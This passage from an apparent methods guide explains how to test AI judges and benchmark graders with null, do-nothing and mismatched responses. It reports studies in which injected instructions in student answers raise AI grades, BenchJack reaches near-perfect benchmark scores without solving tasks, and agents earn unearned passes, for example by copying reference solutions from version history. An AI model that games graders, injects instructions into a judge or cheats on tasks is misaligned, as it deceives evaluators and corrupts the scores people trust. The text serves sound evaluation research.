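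All these judges are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current models. Nor would it be enough to block the ten responses, because GPT-4o also accepted other phrases with similar meanings, one of them for 50% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. (A judge that the researchers retrained to reject such openings accepted almost none of the ten.)

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed results. It reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 51% to 5% on a set of questions from many subjects, but raised it from 88% to 96% on GSM8K. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K also rose, from 13% to 88%.

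### Is the judge solving the question itself?

Surprisingly, the 72B Qwen model did much worse than the 7B one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the response. If both are right, they match, and the judge says yes regardless of the response. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude do this.

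As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K and from 54% to 0% on AIME. This fits the hypothesis, since a judge can't solve a question that isn't in its prompt.

But it can't be the whole explanation. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate only fell from 62% to 50% when the judge had no question to solve. The hypothesis also fits Llama 3 8B poorly, because that judge accepted 82% of null responses to AIME problems, and such a small model could have solved very few of those problems. Some judges may accept anything that looks like part of an exam answer.

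Giving the judge a wrong reference answer would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the question is "What is 12 × 12?" and the tester changes the reference from 144 to 150. The table shows what three kinds of judge would do.

| Response and reference | Judge that compares the two | Judge that checks the reference against its own answer | Judge that accepts anything answer-like |
|---|---|---|---|
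| Stock opening, reference 144 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Stock opening, reference 150 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| "The answer is 144", reference 150 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| "The answer is 150", reference 150 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

If the judge stops accepting the opening when the reference is wrong, it was probably solving the question itself; otherwise, it probably wasn't comparing anything.

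Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran the part of this check that uses real answers. They gave 13 judges questions with right and wrong references, and answers that matched one or the other. Each judge was supposed to accept an answer only if it matched the reference provided. Half of the answers matched, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 50% of the time.

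On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with correct references to 49.8% with wrong ones. Across the judges, the drop was especially large for answers that matched the wrong reference (last row of the table above). The drop almost disappeared when the wrong reference matched the judge's own answer. This is good evidence that these judges were relying on their own knowledge, but it doesn't show that this reliance makes them accept null responses.

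The newer GPT-5 mostly followed the reference, and its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. Reasoning before answering may also help. On the science questions with wrong references, a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons first scored 85.2%, while the ordinary version scored 49.3%.

The wrong references should be plausible. The 49.8% came from references picked at random from other questions, some of which made no sense. With believable wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 77.1%. A tester should also expect some judges to reject a wrong reference, apparently because it is wrong. This may help if the answer key contains mistakes, but the score then measures agreement with the judge's own answers as well as with the key.

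### Instructions hidden in student answers

Students have an obvious reason to influence an AI grader. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, added text to real student answers, using 100 answers to each of 30 questions in subjects including chemistry and essay writing. The text was written without knowledge of the question or the rubric, so a student could prepare it before an exam.

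The researchers tried adding three kinds of text to answers: handwritten instructions to the grader, instructions that another AI model had refined by trial and error, and a long series of made-up grading examples in which every answer got full marks. An attempt counted as a success if the answer scored higher with the added text than without it. Across five graders, 56.9% of attempts succeeded.

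That figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, because grader noise alone would raise some scores. The average change in score is harder to explain by noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, handwritten instructions raised scores by 40% to 83% of the full scale, depending on the subject.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant grader. Each kind of instruction raised its scores in fewer than 10% of cases and sometimes lowered its average score. The made-up examples were more effective, although they contained no direct command. They raised its scores in 40% of cases even when its prompt included a warning about manipulation.

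Such warnings barely changed the grades of ordinary answers, but attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time against most of the other graders. A separate model that screened answers for hidden instructions worked better. With the best screening model, the made-up examples succeeded in 15% to 23% of cases, depending on the grader. These figures assume that every answer the screening model caught could be given its original grade, which in practice would mean removing the added text or grading by hand.

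These were real answers with something added, so some of them deserved good marks anyway. To turn this into a null test, the tester can add a plain request for full marks to an otherwise empty answer. In the medication example, a correct judge would still give this answer 0.4. If its score exceeds that of the empty answer alone by more than the judge's usual noise, the request caused the difference.

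## Program-graded tests: agents that do nothing and answers that are never read

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agent benchmarks usually grade the result with a program instead of a judge. A stock opening or a request for full marks can't sway a program's grade, but the program checks only what it was written to check, which is often the state of a database or a set of files after the agent stops. Sometimes that state is already correct at the start, so an agent that does nothing passes.

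τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, has this problem. Some of its customers want things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse. Refusing changes nothing in the airline's database, so the checking program awards a pass if the database is the same as before. An agent that stops immediately, without looking anything up, also passes.

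In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 6.0% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o. Another trivial agent, which output all the data it had, passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks. It gained the extra passes on tasks where the grading program searches the reply for a short piece of text, which a long enough reply will contain.

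Doing nothing looks even better on measures of consistency, such as one that counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on every attempt. The do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks however many attempts are required. An agent with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all four of four attempts for only 24% of tasks (0.7⁴), so it would rank below the do-nothing agent.

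### Finding and removing the free items

The probe takes five steps:

1. Run an agent that ends every task immediately.
2. Run an agent that picks its actions or answers at random, several times per task.
3. List the items that these agents pass.
4. Rescore all the real systems without those items, using their saved results.
5. Compare the new ranking with the old one.

A random agent will eventually pass almost any item with only a few possible answers. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. The tester should therefore set a maximum pass rate in advance and remove only the items that the random agent passes more often than that. If every item has four options, luck affects them all equally, and an ordinary correction for chance works better than removing items.

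For coding benchmarks, the do-nothing agent submits the code unchanged. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also runs the unchanged code against a benchmark's individual tests. A test that the unchanged code passes can catch damage to existing features, but it can't show that the agent fixed anything.

Subtracting the do-nothing agent's score from every other agent's works badly, though it may seem simpler than removing items. In an invented airline benchmark of 100 tasks, for example, the right outcome is an unchanged database in 40 tasks, and the agent has to change something in the other 60.

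| Agent | Passed, of 40 no-change tasks | Passed, of 60 other tasks | Score | Score minus 40 | Score without the 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 40 | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| A | 38 | 24 | 62% | 22 | 40% |
| B | 24 | 36 | 60% | 20 | 60% |
| C | 4 | 30 | 34% | −6 | 50% |

Subtracting the same amount from every agent's score can't change the ranking. A stays ahead of B, even though B completes 1.5 times as many of the tasks that require action. C scores below zero despite completing half of those tasks. Subtraction would be fair only if every agent passed all 40 free items, but active agents often fail some of them by making changes they shouldn't.

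Removing the no-change tasks also has drawbacks. It leaves 60 tasks instead of 100, which widens the 95% interval around a score of 50% from about ±10 points to ±13. It also hides B's 16 failures on the no-change tasks, which an airline would want to know about because some may be refunds it didn't owe. The tester should report the score on those 40 tasks separately, next to the do-nothing agent's perfect 40, and shouldn't use the score on the other 60 to claim that an agent follows the rules.

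### Where the fault lies

Zhu and colleagues collected their advice in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two conditions. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if the grading program passes an agent exactly when the agent has completed the task.

The refund example can fail either condition, depending on what the task is. If the task is to leave the database unchanged, the do-nothing agent completes it without knowing any ticket rules, so task validity fails. If the task is to give the customer a correct refusal, the agent passes without completing it, so outcome validity fails. Zhu and colleagues list the flaw under task validity in one place and under outcome checks in another. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, since a failure of task validity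 needs a different task and a failure of outcome validity needs an additional check.

They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only GAIA reported a result for anything like a trivial agent; it used a search engine.

The trivial agent should be chosen to suit the check, as KernelBench shows. This benchmark tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics processors, and its checker compares outputs on random inputs. One of the functions it tests subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If the inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the right output is always 0, so a program that ignores its input and returns 0 passes. An agent that always submits a constant would reveal this flaw, while one that submits nothing would not. Using more varied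 tests, Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Most of the flaws they describe in KernelBench concern the range of inputs, including their shape and their layout in memory.

### High scores without solving a task

Trivial agents find only the passes that take no effort. To find passes that take some effort, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed BenchJack, which they describe in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. BenchJack uses a coding agent to check a benchmark's code for eight classes of flaw, list the weaknesses it finds, and then try to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. It had to run each benchmark in the official way and could use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

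| Flaw class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the checking program share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution into the evaluator | The checking program runs code or data that the agent controls |
| LLM-judge prompt injection | Text in a response can act as an instruction to the judge |
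| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to pass |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The program checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The score depends on a report that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, and even there it found a way to pass every task in one part. The number of flaws matters less than how far each one reaches. Most affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single flaw of the second kind can be enough for a near-perfect score. (Patches blocked nearly all the original exploits, though on several benchmarks BenchJack then found others.)

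Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, counted vulnerable tasks instead of flaws. They gave three strong models 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work and told them to look for shortcuts, without showing them the checking programs. The models passed 4,848 times. An AI judge classified about three-quarters of these passes as hacks, in which the model had not done the task. The models hacked 409 of the tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of the 89 tasks were hackable.

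The judge seems to have been fairly accurate, since the researchers checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false alarms. Other models or more attempts would probably reveal more hackable tasks, so 22% is more likely to be too low than too high. The models were told to cheat, so the figure estimates the share of tasks that can be hacked and doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

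Passing an item that a do-nothing agent also passes is no evidence of ability, so testers lose little by removing it. A hackable task can still provide good evidence if the agent did the work, and removing all such tasks would eliminate more than half of Terminal-Bench 2.0. It makes more sense to keep these tasks until they can be repaired, and to check how each agent passed them.

### Passes that agents didn't earn

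In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks for unearned passes, in which the agent got full credit but its solution doesn't show the ability the task was supposed to test. AI judges read the record of each run and treated the pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it.

Some unearned passes involve no evidence of cheating. One agent wrote all seven tests it was asked for but put them in a new file, although the grading rubric required an existing one. Luo and colleagues count a pass as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent used a specific trick, did so knowingly, and affected or meant to affect its grade.

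The table shows violations on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. It covers only tasks that the compared models had passed, and counts a task as having a violation if any passing attempt involved one.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
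| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

Luo and colleagues warn against concluding that models became less honest and then suddenly improved, because they used existing runs whose settings differed. Most of the recent drop came from agents no longer copying reference solutions out of the code's version history, and those agents may simply have lost access to it.

A model that stops cheating on a task may then fail it, which removes the task from the comparison, but this explains only a small part of the drop in violations. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the older model had violations on 24 and the newer one on 4.

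The labels are somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers labeled 39 runs and agreed on 34 of them about whether the pass was earned, but their kappa was only 0.25. A kappa that low implies that they would have agreed on about 83% of runs by chance, so one label must have been much more common than the other. However, the AI judges gave the same label as the researchers on all 31 runs where the two researchers agreed on the full three-way label.

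Yao and colleagues checked whether the submitted code was correct, rather than how the agent produced it. For each passing run, an AI model wrote new tests based on the task's instructions. The researchers kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second model rejected any that required something the instructions didn't. Of 4,487 passing runs on five coding benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

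One task, for example, was to let programmers assign new values to selected positions in a list. An agent's code worked when the new values came from a separate list. When they came from the same list, in reverse order, the code overwrote values it still needed. The benchmark's own tests used only separate lists.

A tester needs both audits to know whether the work is right and whether the agent did it. An agent that copies a correct reference solution would pass Yao and colleagues' tests, even though Luo and colleagues would call the pass unearned.

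### When capable models score almost nothing

Grading programs can also give good systems scores that are too low. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports larger errors in cybersecurity benchmarks, which are also graded by programs but consist of questions rather than agent tasks. On the CyberMetric benchmark, the specialized cybersecurity model Foundation-Sec scored 1.0% and Google's Gemma-4 scored 4.0%, while the median for unaffected models was 91.9%.

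The cause was a line in the prompt that told models to answer in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the letter of the chosen option. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of the 500 questions, and Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404. The extractor, the code that finds the answer in a response, found no valid letter, and the benchmark counted these responses as wrong. A better extractor wouldn't have helped because the rejected responses didn't contain an answer. Removing the placeholder restored valid responses.

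Other parts of the process caused similar failures:

| Benchmark and model | Original score | Cause | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | 0.3% | The extractor required an exact match | 80.0% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | Generation stopped at the first line break, before the answer | 85.9% |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | The length limit was below the provider's minimum, so every request failed | 81.4% |

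GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval without receiving any of the questions. The program stored error messages as the model's responses, and the extractor occasionally picked out the correct letter from one, so the score is a kind of floor for null responses.

These are the worst cases. The choice of extractor affected eight of the ten models, but the median difference was only 1.3 points. Even so, when Berriche and colleagues standardized the prompts, settings and scoring, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

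As a counterpart to the do-nothing agent, the tester can submit the reference solutions, which should all pass. Any failure points to a broken task or checking program. The tester should also submit correct answers in several formats, such as "B", "(B)" and "The answer is B", if the instructions allow them. This would expose an extractor that is too strict, but not CyberMetric's problem, because an answer written in advance doesn't depend on how a model reacts to the prompt.

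To catch prompt problems, the tester needs to count each model's empty and unreadable responses and read some of them. If the responses contain answers that the extractor missed, the tester only needs to rescore the saved responses with a better extractor. If they contain no answers, the prompt or generation settings are probably at fault, and the tester has to change them and rerun the model.

Unreadable responses can also raise a score if the program leaves them out of the total. In one part of CTI-Bench, another cybersecurity benchmark, the program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, so it reported a score of 100%. The score over all 1,000 questions was 0.2%.

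## Predicting the score with the response withheld

A response-blind predictor is a model that predicts the score from the question or the rubric, without seeing the response. A person could guess many of the verdicts in the same way from the medication rubric alone. Chatbots rarely tell people to take someone else's prescription, so almost every answer will meet criterion 10. Naming warning signs takes more care, so more answers will fail criterion 4.

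Building one takes five steps:

1. Run the judge on a large set of responses and save its verdict on each criterion.
2. Delete the responses, keeping only the verdicts and the text of each criterion (or question).
3. Train a new classifier to predict the verdict from that text.
4. Test it on questions and criteria that it didn't see in training.
5. Compare its accuracy with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common verdict.

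If 80% of verdicts are "met", always guessing "met" is right 80% of the time, so a predictor with 82% accuracy is only slightly better than that guess. When one verdict is much more common, balanced accuracy is a useful second measure. It averages the predictor's accuracy on "met" verdicts and its accuracy on "unmet" verdicts, so always making the same guess scores 50%.

A predictor trained on a criterion can memorize how often responses met it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that 34 standard criteria recur across HealthBench's questions and make up 14.1% of all its criteria. The tester should therefore keep all copies of a criterion on the same side of the split, and do the same with all the criteria for a question. The medication rubric uses the same ten criteria for every question, so the tester doesn't need a classifier. The tester can find the more common verdict for each criterion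 on half of the questions and guess that verdict for the other half.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers first used such predictors on datasets for natural language inference. In this task, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the hypothesis must be true, might be true or must be false given the premise. If the premise says that two dogs are running through a field, a hypothesis that the pets are sitting on a couch must be false, but nobody should be able to tell that from the hypothesis alone.

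Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on hypotheses alone, and it beat the majority-class baseline on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, the largest, its accuracy was 69.0%, against a baseline of 34.3%. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% with a simple classifier and looked for the clues it was using. Crowd workers had written a true, a false and a possibly true hypothesis for every premise. They tended to use words like "nobody" and "sleeping" in the false hypotheses and general words like "animal" in the true ones. The possibly true hypotheses tended to be longer, because workers added details.

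Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models on the examples their predictor got wrong. The best model was 72.7% accurate on these, compared with 86.5% overall, and the researchers concluded that such models relied heavily on the clues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested that conclusion more directly. They took examples that a simple model could get right, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. A model trained on the ordinary data mostly used the premise, even though the clues were available. It gave the new label for 75% to 90% of the edited examples in seven of eight categories, and for 42% in the eighth.

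A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a partial-input predictor fails on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset that has three copies of each example, each with a different label and with the premise replaced by that label. A predictor that sees only the hypothesis can't do better than chance, but a model that also sees the premise can get everything right without any reasoning. Similarly, a rubric-only predictor could fail to detect that a judge rewards responses for repeating the rubric's keywords, because that shortcut depends on both the rubric and the response.

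*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers can also predict the labels in datasets written by language models, and that a classifier trained on one model's data does well on another's. Having a model write the rubric is therefore unlikely to remove clues to the score from the rubric's wording.

### Predicting a judge's verdicts from the rubric

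*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to AI judges, using two benchmarks. The first, HealthBench, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark in Chinese. The second, from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has 101 research tasks and 2,593 criteria, all written by people.

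Four small models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and the medical models MedGemma and MedLLaMA) answered the HealthBench conversations. A single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marked each criterion as met or unmet. For each of the four models, the researchers trained PubMedBERT, a classifier for biomedical text, on 80% of the criteria and tested it on the rest. They don't mention keeping all copies of a repeated criterion on the same side of the split.

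| Model that wrote the responses | Predictor's accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Predictor's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 82.6% | 89.4% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 88.1% | 81.7% |
| MedGemma | 88.6% | 83.4% | 86.7% |
| MedLLaMA | 90.0% | 78.3% | 88.1% |

The baselines are for the larger of two HealthBench sets. The balanced accuracies are far above 50%, so the text of a criterion clearly carries information about the verdict. But for Gemma and Llama, always guessing the same verdict would have been right more often than the predictor. The likely reason is that the researchers adjusted the training to give the rarer verdict more weight, which raises balanced accuracy at the expense of ordinary accuracy. They report that a simpler classifier based on word frequencies beat the majority guess on accuracy too. (The tables aren't fully consistent. Another one puts PubMedBERT's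 accuracy for MedGemma at 79.2%.)

The results were similar on ResearchRubrics, where the responses came only from Gemma and Llama. Predictors trained on one HealthBench set also did better than chance on the other, so they hadn't just memorized one set.

One source of the information may be the wording of the criteria. Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that "met" then means that the response commits the fault. A competent model would rarely meet a criterion such as "recommends antibiotics for a cold", so a predictor can guess "not met" from the wording alone.

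Human verdicts are partly predictable too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments of responses against HealthBench's 34 standard criteria. Although the physicians could see the responses, the criterion alone explained 15.8% of the variance in their verdicts, compared with only 2.4% for the physician's identity. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so a judge that passed responses at the same rate on every criterion would be making mistakes.

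In machine translation, researchers treat this kind of prediction as useful. *PreQuEL* (2022) uses only the source sentence to predict how good its translation will be, which is possible because some sentences are harder to translate than others.

### Reversing the response, then the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues recognized that difficulty might explain their result, so they also tested whether the judge's verdict changes when it should. For each of 500 HealthBench conversations, they picked one criterion and had Mistral-7B, another small model, write one response that satisfied it and one that violated it. The judge marked both, which gave 493 usable pairs. The table compares the judge's results with those expected from tossing a coin for each response.

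| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Right way round | 186 (37.7%) | 25% |
| Wrong way round | 88 (17.8%) | 25% |
| Both met | 107 (21.7%) | 25% |
| Both unmet | 112 (22.7%) | 25% |

The judge gave credit to 59% of the responses written to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those written to violate it. This is a poor result, but errors in the pairs may explain some of it. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but don't report how many were wrong. If a criterion describes a fault, "satisfying" it could mean either committing the fault or avoiding it, and the verdicts would be reversed if Mistral and the judge interpreted this differently. Randomness may also have contributed, because the paper lists a temperature of 1.0 for all models. It doesn't report how often verdicts changed on identical responses.

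The judge probably still accounts for a substantial part of the problem. Chen and colleagues tested mostly small judges, which also missed most of the human-confirmed edits that should have changed their verdicts.

In the other experiment, Mistral reversed the criterion and the response stayed the same. The judge's verdict changed for 16.8% of 1,000 responses from Gemma and 32.2% of about 1,000 from Llama. A correct judge would sometimes give the same verdict, although Bagaria and colleagues expected it to change every time. For example, a response that doesn't mention ambulances meets neither "tells the user to call an ambulance" nor "tells the user not to call an ambulance".

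Nearly all the unchanged verdicts could be of this kind. The judge marked both versions as unmet for 824 of Gemma's responses and 646 of Llama's. It marked both as met, which is much harder to justify, for only 8 of Gemma's and 31 of Llama's. For each model, the true number of errors could lie almost anywhere between the two counts, so the 16.8% and 32.2% are weak evidence about the judge. A better reversal would be "does not tell the user to call an ambulance", because every response meets exactly one of the two versions.

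Both experiments used only one judge, a 7B model that is now old. A stronger judge might do much better, so a tester would need to repeat the experiments on the judge in use.

### Why a predictable judge may still be reading everything

Suppose a rubric has equal numbers of easy and hard criteria, and that 90% of responses meet each easy criterion while 20% meet each hard one. A rubric-only predictor learns to guess "met" for the easy criteria and "unmet" for the hard ones, so it is right (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85% of the time. The majority-class baseline, which always guesses "met", is right only 55% of the time. The predictor therefore beats the baseline by 30 percentage points even if the judge reads every response and never makes a mistake.

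The table compares this perfect judge with two that ignore the response. The "exceptions" are the 15% of cases where the correct verdict differs from the usual one for that criterion.

| Judge | Predictor's accuracy | Judge's agreement with people | Agreement on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every response and is always right | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Always gives the usual verdict for the criterion | 100% | 85% | 0% |
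| Says "met" at random, 90% of the time for easy criteria and 20% for hard ones | 85% | 75% | 17% |

The predictor can't distinguish the perfect judge from the one that answers at random, but it does provide a better baseline for agreement with people. On this rubric, a judge could reach 85% agreement without reading anything. The cases where the judge's verdict differs from the prediction are more informative, and checking them requires human verdicts only on those cases.

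Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, report a real case where the same clue affected some judges and not others. They studied benchmarks in which a judge reads the record of an AI agent's failed run and identifies the step that caused the failure. For one agent, a classifier that looked at each step separately picked the right one in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 did so in 58.8%. The benchmark's builders had inserted the errors, which left traces in the wording. The agent's written reasoning also stopped after the faulty step in all but one of the runs.

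Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.0. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Unlike the general-purpose judges, they had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. No one could have identified which judges had this problem from the classifier's perfect score.

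On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the current step each got 82 of 163 cases right. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 cases that the classifier missed, so their abilities were quite different despite the identical totals.

Sometimes the labels can be predicted without reading any text. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that only 11.1% of failures in τ-bench had a decisive step that replaying the run could verify. For the others, the label was a convention, usually the point where the agent gave up. A rule that always picks the last step does well on such labels.

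### Measuring how much the response matters

What separates the perfect judge from the other two is how much its score varies with the response once the item is fixed. Measuring this takes several responses to each item and repeated scores for each response:

*W* = the average variance among scores for different responses to the same item, using one score per response

*N* = the average variance among repeated scores for the same response

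response effect = *W* − *N*

*W* includes both the judge's noise and the variation due to the responses, so subtracting *N* leaves only the latter. Dividing this difference by *W* gives the share of the variation within an item that is due to the response.

The variance of a yes/no verdict that is "met" with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an easy criterion and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a hard one, so *W* averages 0.125 for the perfect judge. Its verdicts never change on a rerun, so *N* is 0 and the response effect is 0.125. The random judge also has a *W* of 0.125, but its verdicts vary just as much when it scores the same response again, so its response effect is 0. The judge that always gives the usual verdict has no variation within a criterion, so its effect is also 0.

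For the medication judge, the procedure could be:

1. Collect eight answers to each of 50 questions, from several chatbots. Include some that a pharmacist has rated as good and some rated as bad.
2. Score every answer once. Calculate the variance of the eight scores for each question and average the 50 results to get *W*.
3. Score every answer four more times. Calculate the variance of the five scores for each answer and average the 400 results to get *N*.
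4. Subtract *N* from *W*.
5. Check that the answers the pharmacist rated higher also score higher.

This takes 2,000 judge calls. If four of the answers to one question score 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, their variance is 0.043. A judge that changes 2% of its criterion verdicts between runs has a noise variance of about 0.001 on the ten-criterion score, so almost all the variation comes from differences between the answers.

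Other judges are much noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 44.7% of the variance in two judges' scores came from rescoring. Without step 3, a tester could mistake this noise for sensitivity to the response. Stored replies hide the noise. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that 99.8% of repeated requests initially returned a stored reply.

The response effect also depends on which responses the tester collects. If all eight answers are about equally good, even an excellent judge will give them similar scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about reliability statistics, which depend partly on the spread of the responses as well as on the judge. Including answers of known quality in step 1 reduces this problem.

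A large response effect shows only that something about the response affects the score. A judge that counted words would also show a large effect, so step 5 checks the direction.

A large effect also does not mean that the judge can rank systems. Anand had nine judges score answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). On questions from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, consistent differences between systems accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores. A system can do well on one question and badly on the next, so a judge may react strongly to individual answers while the systems' averages stay close together.

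### Pairing questions with the wrong answers

Simply deleting the response from the judge's prompt and checking whether the verdict stays the same gives results that are hard to interpret. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain that a prompt with a missing part is unlike the model's usual inputs, so the model's behavior may just reflect the odd input. They instead replaced part of each example with the same part of another example, which keeps the input looking normal. They found that how much models relied on clues in only part of the input depended mainly on the dataset.

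A mismatched-response baseline applies this idea to scoring. The tester pairs each question with the response to a different question, scores all the pairs, and compares their average score with that of the real pairs. A simple way to make the pairs is to shuffle the questions and give each one the next question's response, with the last question getting the first one's, so that no question keeps its own response.

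Krishnappa and colleagues built the RECOM dataset around this comparison. They collected 15,000 open-ended questions posted on Reddit's AskReddit forum in September 2025, after the five models they tested had come out. The models, all with 7 to 10 billion parameters, had to answer in under 50 words. The researchers dropped every question that any model declined to answer, which left 11,528. They used each metric to compare a model's answer with people's direct replies to the question, and then to compare the model's answer to another question with those same replies.

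Shuffling removes the connection between question and answer but keeps the average length, vocabulary and tone constant, because both conditions contain exactly the same answers. A metric that rewarded any fluent 30-word paragraph would give both conditions the same average score. A blank response can't reveal this shortcut, because it also differs from a real answer in length, vocabulary and tone.

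The table shows the results for two similarity metrics and three AI judges. Cosine similarity turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Cohen's *d* is an average difference divided by a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the real answer scores higher more than nine times out of ten when *d* is 2, but only slightly more than half the time when *d* is 0.1.

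| Instrument | Real pairs | Mismatched pairs | *d*, real against mismatched | Largest *d* between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 28.6% to 29.2% | 4.7% | about 2 | under 0.1 |
| BERTScore precision | 84.8% to 86.7% | 83.5% | about 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Judges, relevance (1 to 5) | 4.07 to 4.59 | 1.20 to 1.21 | 3.2 to 3.5 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Judges, fit with people's replies (1 to 5) | 2.85 to 3.20 | 1.11 to 1.18 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.10 to 0.16 |

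Cosine similarity easily separates real answers from mismatched ones, but can't rank the five models. Krishnappa and colleagues suspect that this is because the encoder was trained to represent texts on the same topic similarly, so five on-topic answers get nearly the same score. They didn't test this explanation directly. BERTScore precision appears to rank the models better, but most of that difference disappears after an adjustment for length.

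Cosine similarity may also have failed to rank the five models simply because they are about equally good. The judges barely separated them on fit with people's replies either, and nobody had ranked the models independently. Adding a model that people clearly rate as worse would help settle the question. If cosine similarity gave that model the same score as the other five, the metric would be at fault.

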